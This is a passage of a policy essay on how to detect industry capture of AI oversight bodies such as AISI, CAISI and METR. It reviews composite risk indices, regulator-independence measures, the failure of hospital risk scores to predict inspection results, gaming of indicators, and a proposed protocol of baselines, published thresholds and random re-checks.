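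The normal rate is also uncertain. Emery and Faccio cite a study in which 15 of 55 medical reviewers of cancer drugs at the FDA, or 27%, later worked for or advised drug companies. *Foot Out the Door*, which covers US officials under George W. Bush and Obama, found that about 6.5% of those who left senior or policy posts became registered lobbyists. If the normal share of departing AI testers who join AI companies is 27% rather than 20%, an alarm set at eight or more of 20 leavers would go off falsely about 15% of the time instead of the intended 3%.

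### Building one score from many signs

A composite index, the sort of thing Carpenter wanted for US agencies, combines many measures into one score. Media Capture Risk Map's *Methodology* (2026) explains how a team led by the University of Perugia built one for news media in 32 European countries, including Türkiye. The team collected 306 variables from 14 sources and scaled each from 0 to 1 using (x − min) / (max − min), reversing the scale where a high value meant less risk. It then took weighted averages in stages. The media themselves count for half of the final score, and the political system and society for a quarter each.

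Researchers have to choose what such an index includes, and this one includes education and political participation, which may make capture easier or harder but are not forms of it. The indicator most closely related to capture, political and business influence on the media, makes up only 13.5% of the total.

The weights are also a matter of judgement. The team based them on the research literature and EU policy, then discussed them with outside experts. Using a different scaling method barely changed the rankings, but this doesn't test the weights. The team also found that the indicators within each group tended to rise and fall together, which suggests they are consistent but doesn't show that they are accurate.

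The results look sensible, with Türkiye at the highest risk and the Nordic countries at the lowest. The team notes that many other sources also rate the Nordic countries well. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the index draws on several well-known country ratings and would probably agree with them.

Averaging the signs can also hide a severe failure on one of them. Suppose an index scores five signs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) and weights them equally. A body that scores 1 on one sign and 0 on the other four gets 0.2 overall, and so does a body that scores 0.2 on all five. An institute whose minister rewrote its findings could therefore get the same score as one with five minor blemishes.

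Indices of regulators' legal independence have similar faults. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, point out that the central bank index used weights that simply seemed most plausible to its makers. Other indices score a law that doesn't address some point as if it gave no protection. The index behind the study of European telecoms prices counted wider powers as greater independence, so part of the benefit the study attributed to independence may have come from regulators having enough power to do their job.

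Hanretty and Koop surveyed 175 agencies around the world and used the answers to set the weight of each legal provision. Their statistical model, borrowed from educational testing, treats each agency as a pupil and each provision as an exam question. A provision gets a large weight if agencies that have it also tend to have the other protections. Four common items did not fit this pattern, including who appoints the board and who appoints the chief executive. The most informative item was the length of board members' terms.

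Better weights only slightly improved predictions of how agencies behave. Across 16 Western European regulators, they raised the correlation between legal independence and independence in practice from 0.23 to 0.34. With so few agencies, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Legal indices also change too slowly to give a warning. According to the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators*, the average independence score of utility regulators in its member countries moved from 4.11 to 4.14 out of 6 between 2018 and 2023. An AI institute can lose its director, its mission and its right to publish in a few months without any change in the law.

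A more promising design comes from European media regulation. *Measuring independence* (Irion and Ledger, 2013) describes a tool with 42 indicators of a regulator's legal position and 36 of its practice. It gives separate results for law and practice in five areas, such as finances and the autonomy of decision-makers. A low score or a large gap between law and practice is an "attention point" for people who know the country to investigate. In a trial, the tool flagged Ofcom, the British communications regulator, because a minister appoints its board members. Experts judged that Britain's rules on public appointments dealt with the risk, whereas a single score would have marked Ofcom down without prompting anyone to check.

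### An index that failed its test

Nobody has shown that any of these indices can predict which bodies will lose their independence. English hospitals provide a rare test of whether a large set of indicators can predict a later judgement of any kind.

The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and whistleblowers' reports, into a risk score. Each indicator scored 0, 1 or 2, and the risk score was the total as a percentage of the worst possible total. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared these scores with the results of 103 later inspections of NHS trusts, the organisations that run the hospitals.

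The scores did not predict the results. Inspectors found poor performance at 39 of the 50 trusts in the higher-risk bands (78%) and at 43 of the 53 in the lower-risk bands (81%).

The tool seemed to do better at finding the 13 trusts with the worst inspection rating. If only the highest risk band counted as an alarm, it classified 72.8% of trusts correctly. But only six of its 27 alarms (22%) were right, almost the same share as in the invented example above, and it missed seven of the 13 trusts. A tool that never raised an alarm would have been correct for 87% of trusts, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a warning system for rare events.

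In *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?* (2019), Allen, Walshe and colleagues tried to improve on this by letting a statistical model choose the weights. They had complete data on 57 indicators for 120 trusts. When they fitted the model to the half that inspectors had visited first, it matched every rating. It then predicted only 24% of ratings correctly in the other half, about what chance would produce.

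The model used nearly as many indicators as there were trusts to fit it to, so it could match patterns in the first group that didn't hold elsewhere. The problem would be worse for AI oversight, because there are few bodies and even fewer known losses of independence. Anyone who claims to have derived the right weights from the record of AI bodies should have to show that those weights work on cases that weren't used to derive them.

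The inspectors' ratings in the hospital studies may themselves be wrong, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge, in which case the indicators may be better than they look.

### Gaming the measures

People change their behaviour when they know it is being measured. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied English health care in the 2000s, when the government set targets and threatened managers who missed them with severe consequences. A companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, explains that when reported figures meet a target, outsiders cannot tell whether all is well or whether the organisation has neglected what wasn't measured, met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or misreported the figures.

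The article separates a few good measures, which it calls dials, from a larger group of imperfect ones, which it calls tin openers. Nearly every sign in the table is a tin opener, which means it gives a reason to investigate but often raises false alarms or misses real problems.

Hospitals also tried to look better during inspections. *Accounting for failure* quotes an informant who described hospitals rolling out the red carpet and "sending people who are a bit smelly on leave for the day". Unannounced visits helped counter this.

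AI bodies and developers could game the warning signs, much as US officials gamed a threshold by keeping their pay just below the limit for job restrictions. A developer could hire a former tester through a consultancy to keep the move out of a register of jobs. It could give an evaluator more days of access but fewer staff to interview. An institute could maintain its publication count by splitting one report into four. Pairing measures makes this harder. For example, counting both days of access and interviews leaves a developer less room to improve one at the expense of the other.

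An overseer can also use a measure to defend itself. Irion and Ledger report a 2013 survey in which 12 of 16 European media regulators had applied the independence tool to themselves, and several had cited the results to protect themselves from possible interference. None knew of an outsider who had applied it to a regulator. Self-assessment takes few resources and may help an honest body resist pressure from a minister, but a compromised body can answer in its own favor.

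### Punishing the bodies that disclose most

A monitor would be wrong to treat every disclosure as a fault. METR has disclosed its staff's social ties to AI companies and the free tokens it received, and critics have used some of this against it. Under such scoring, an evaluator that had the same ties but disclosed nothing would do better, which would encourage others not to disclose theirs.

Hanretty and Koop found that agencies with greater obligations to report to the legislature tended to have more legal independence, and the OECD found that more independent regulators had more accountability measures. Reporting duties are therefore not a sign of weakness at other regulators.

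The Media Capture Risk Map fills a gap in its data with the median value from the five most similar countries. That is reasonable when a statistical office has not collected a figure. But if an index of AI oversight bodies did the same, a body that chose to hide a figure would receive a typical score for its group, which might be much better than it deserved.

Publishing a range of possible scores would be fairer when an evaluator withholds some items. Suppose one evaluator discloses all ten items in an index and averages 0.3, where 1 is the highest risk. A second discloses seven, which average 0.2, and withholds three. Its true score would be 0.14 if the withheld items all scored 0, and 0.44 if they all scored 1. Readers could then see that the second evaluator might be either safer or riskier than the first.

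### Who would do the watching?

Anyone who watches an oversight body may also have interests or come under pressure. The World Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries' business rules, in 2021 because of data irregularities. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that an outside investigation found that the bank's former chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed for China to be ranked more favourably. The board of the International Monetary Fund, which Georgieva then led, later cleared her, as LSE Blogs notes. Whoever was right, governments have a reason to pressure the people who compile a ranking they care about.

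*Whitehouse Introduces Legislation to Prevent "Agency Capture"* (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, 2011) describes two bills that the US senator proposed after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One would have created an office to investigate and report on capture throughout the government, much as inspectors general investigate misconduct and waste inside federal agencies. The other would have made agencies list on a public website who had commented on each rule, what kind of interest they represented and whether they had affected the outcome.

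Whitehouse wanted to put the investigators in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's own staff. They could look for industry influence at an agency the president disliked, but could hardly be trusted to report that the president was controlling a testing centre. In The Regulatory Review's *How Government Can Root Out Regulatory Capture*, Whitehouse also suggested a role for OIRA, an OMB office, although OIRA's own reviews may be open to business lobbying.

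Existing inspectors general are also vulnerable to political pressure. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. H.R. 9725, a House bill, would abolish the council that coordinates their work and move some of its functions to OMB, according to CREW's *Letter in opposition to the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General* (2026). POGO's *Don't Put Independent Watchdog Office Under White House Control* objects that the bill would introduce conflicts of interest. Britain's National Audit Office is better protected because it reports to Parliament and ministers cannot dismiss its head. It could examine AISI, but it may not question the merits of government policy. Neither country's public auditors have a general right to inspect a private evaluator such as METR.

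Legislatures can demand documents and question officials in public. Whitehouse writes that a Senate hearing found bipartisan agreement that congressional oversight can defend against capture, but also notes that the interests behind capture obstruct legislation in Congress. Legislators also have party loyalties and take donations from the companies concerned, so a request is more persuasive when it comes from both parties, as the letters about CAISSI's unpublished work did.

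Courts are harder for a company or minister to pressure, and they can compel testimony. The public learned from a trial that OpenAI's safety committee had asked the company to delay models. But judges can examine a subject only if someone with the legal right and enough money to sue brings a case, and their rulings may come years late.

Academics have done most of the research on capture in other industries, and they can compare bodies over long periods. Carpenter worried about their dependence on outside money. They also have a professional incentive to find something striking among many measures, which is another source of false alarms. They can reduce that risk by publishing their measures and thresholds before they collect the data.

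Rival auditors are probably the best judges of whether a test was sound. But they may find fault with a competitor to win business, or go easy on it because they expect it to check their work next year. Assigning the checker at random and paying it from a common fund would weaken both incentives.

None of these watchers could do the whole job alone, so it would make sense for academics to publish the figures, a public auditor to verify the confidential records and a legislature to demand answers. Someone who wanted to suppress a warning would then have to influence several institutions with different weaknesses.

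### A protocol for AI bodies

The monitor would start with a baseline, recorded when the oversight body is founded, of its mandate, income, staff's previous employers, terms of access, share of tests published and rules for dismissing the head. AISI and CAISI are already about three years old, so someone would have to reconstruct their baselines from archived web pages, accounts and early reports. A baseline cannot show that industry controlled a body from the beginning, which is a reason to compare each body with similar ones too.

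Next, the monitor would fix the thresholds and publish them, along with how often it expects each to be crossed by chance. One threshold might be that 21 of the 60 people who leave over three years join AI companies. Another might be any dismissal of a director within 90 days of a critical report. Publishing thresholds makes them easier to game, but keeping them secret would let the monitor move them to protect a body it likes or accuse one it dislikes. The monitor should also publish the underlying figures, so readers can notice if a body always stays just short of a threshold.

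When a measure crosses its threshold, the people responsible would have to explain why within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. If a minister dismissed the director, the minister would have to explain, not the institute. The explanation should include something outsiders can check. For example, an institute that blames a budget cut for its missing reports can show that it also cancelled tests. Requiring only an explanation suits a warning that may be wrong four times out of five. Cutting a body's funds or replacing its leaders on the same evidence would badly damage healthy bodies and give politicians a new pretext for taking control.

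The last step is for a second team to repeat some of the body's decisions, as engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. The second team should choose them at random and not tell the first team which ones. Suppose an institute makes 30 assessments in a year, and five are too lenient. If the second team repeats six, it has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the five. Even then, it might miss the fault, especially if it used the same poor methods as the first team.

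The re-checks should include bodies that have set off no alarm. Otherwise nobody will learn how many lenient bodies the signs miss or how many healthy ones they flag, and there will be no measured rates to replace the invented 70% and 30%. Developers can currently refuse a second team access to their models, so the re-checks probably need a legal mandate. Illinois's annual audits would be a good place to try them.
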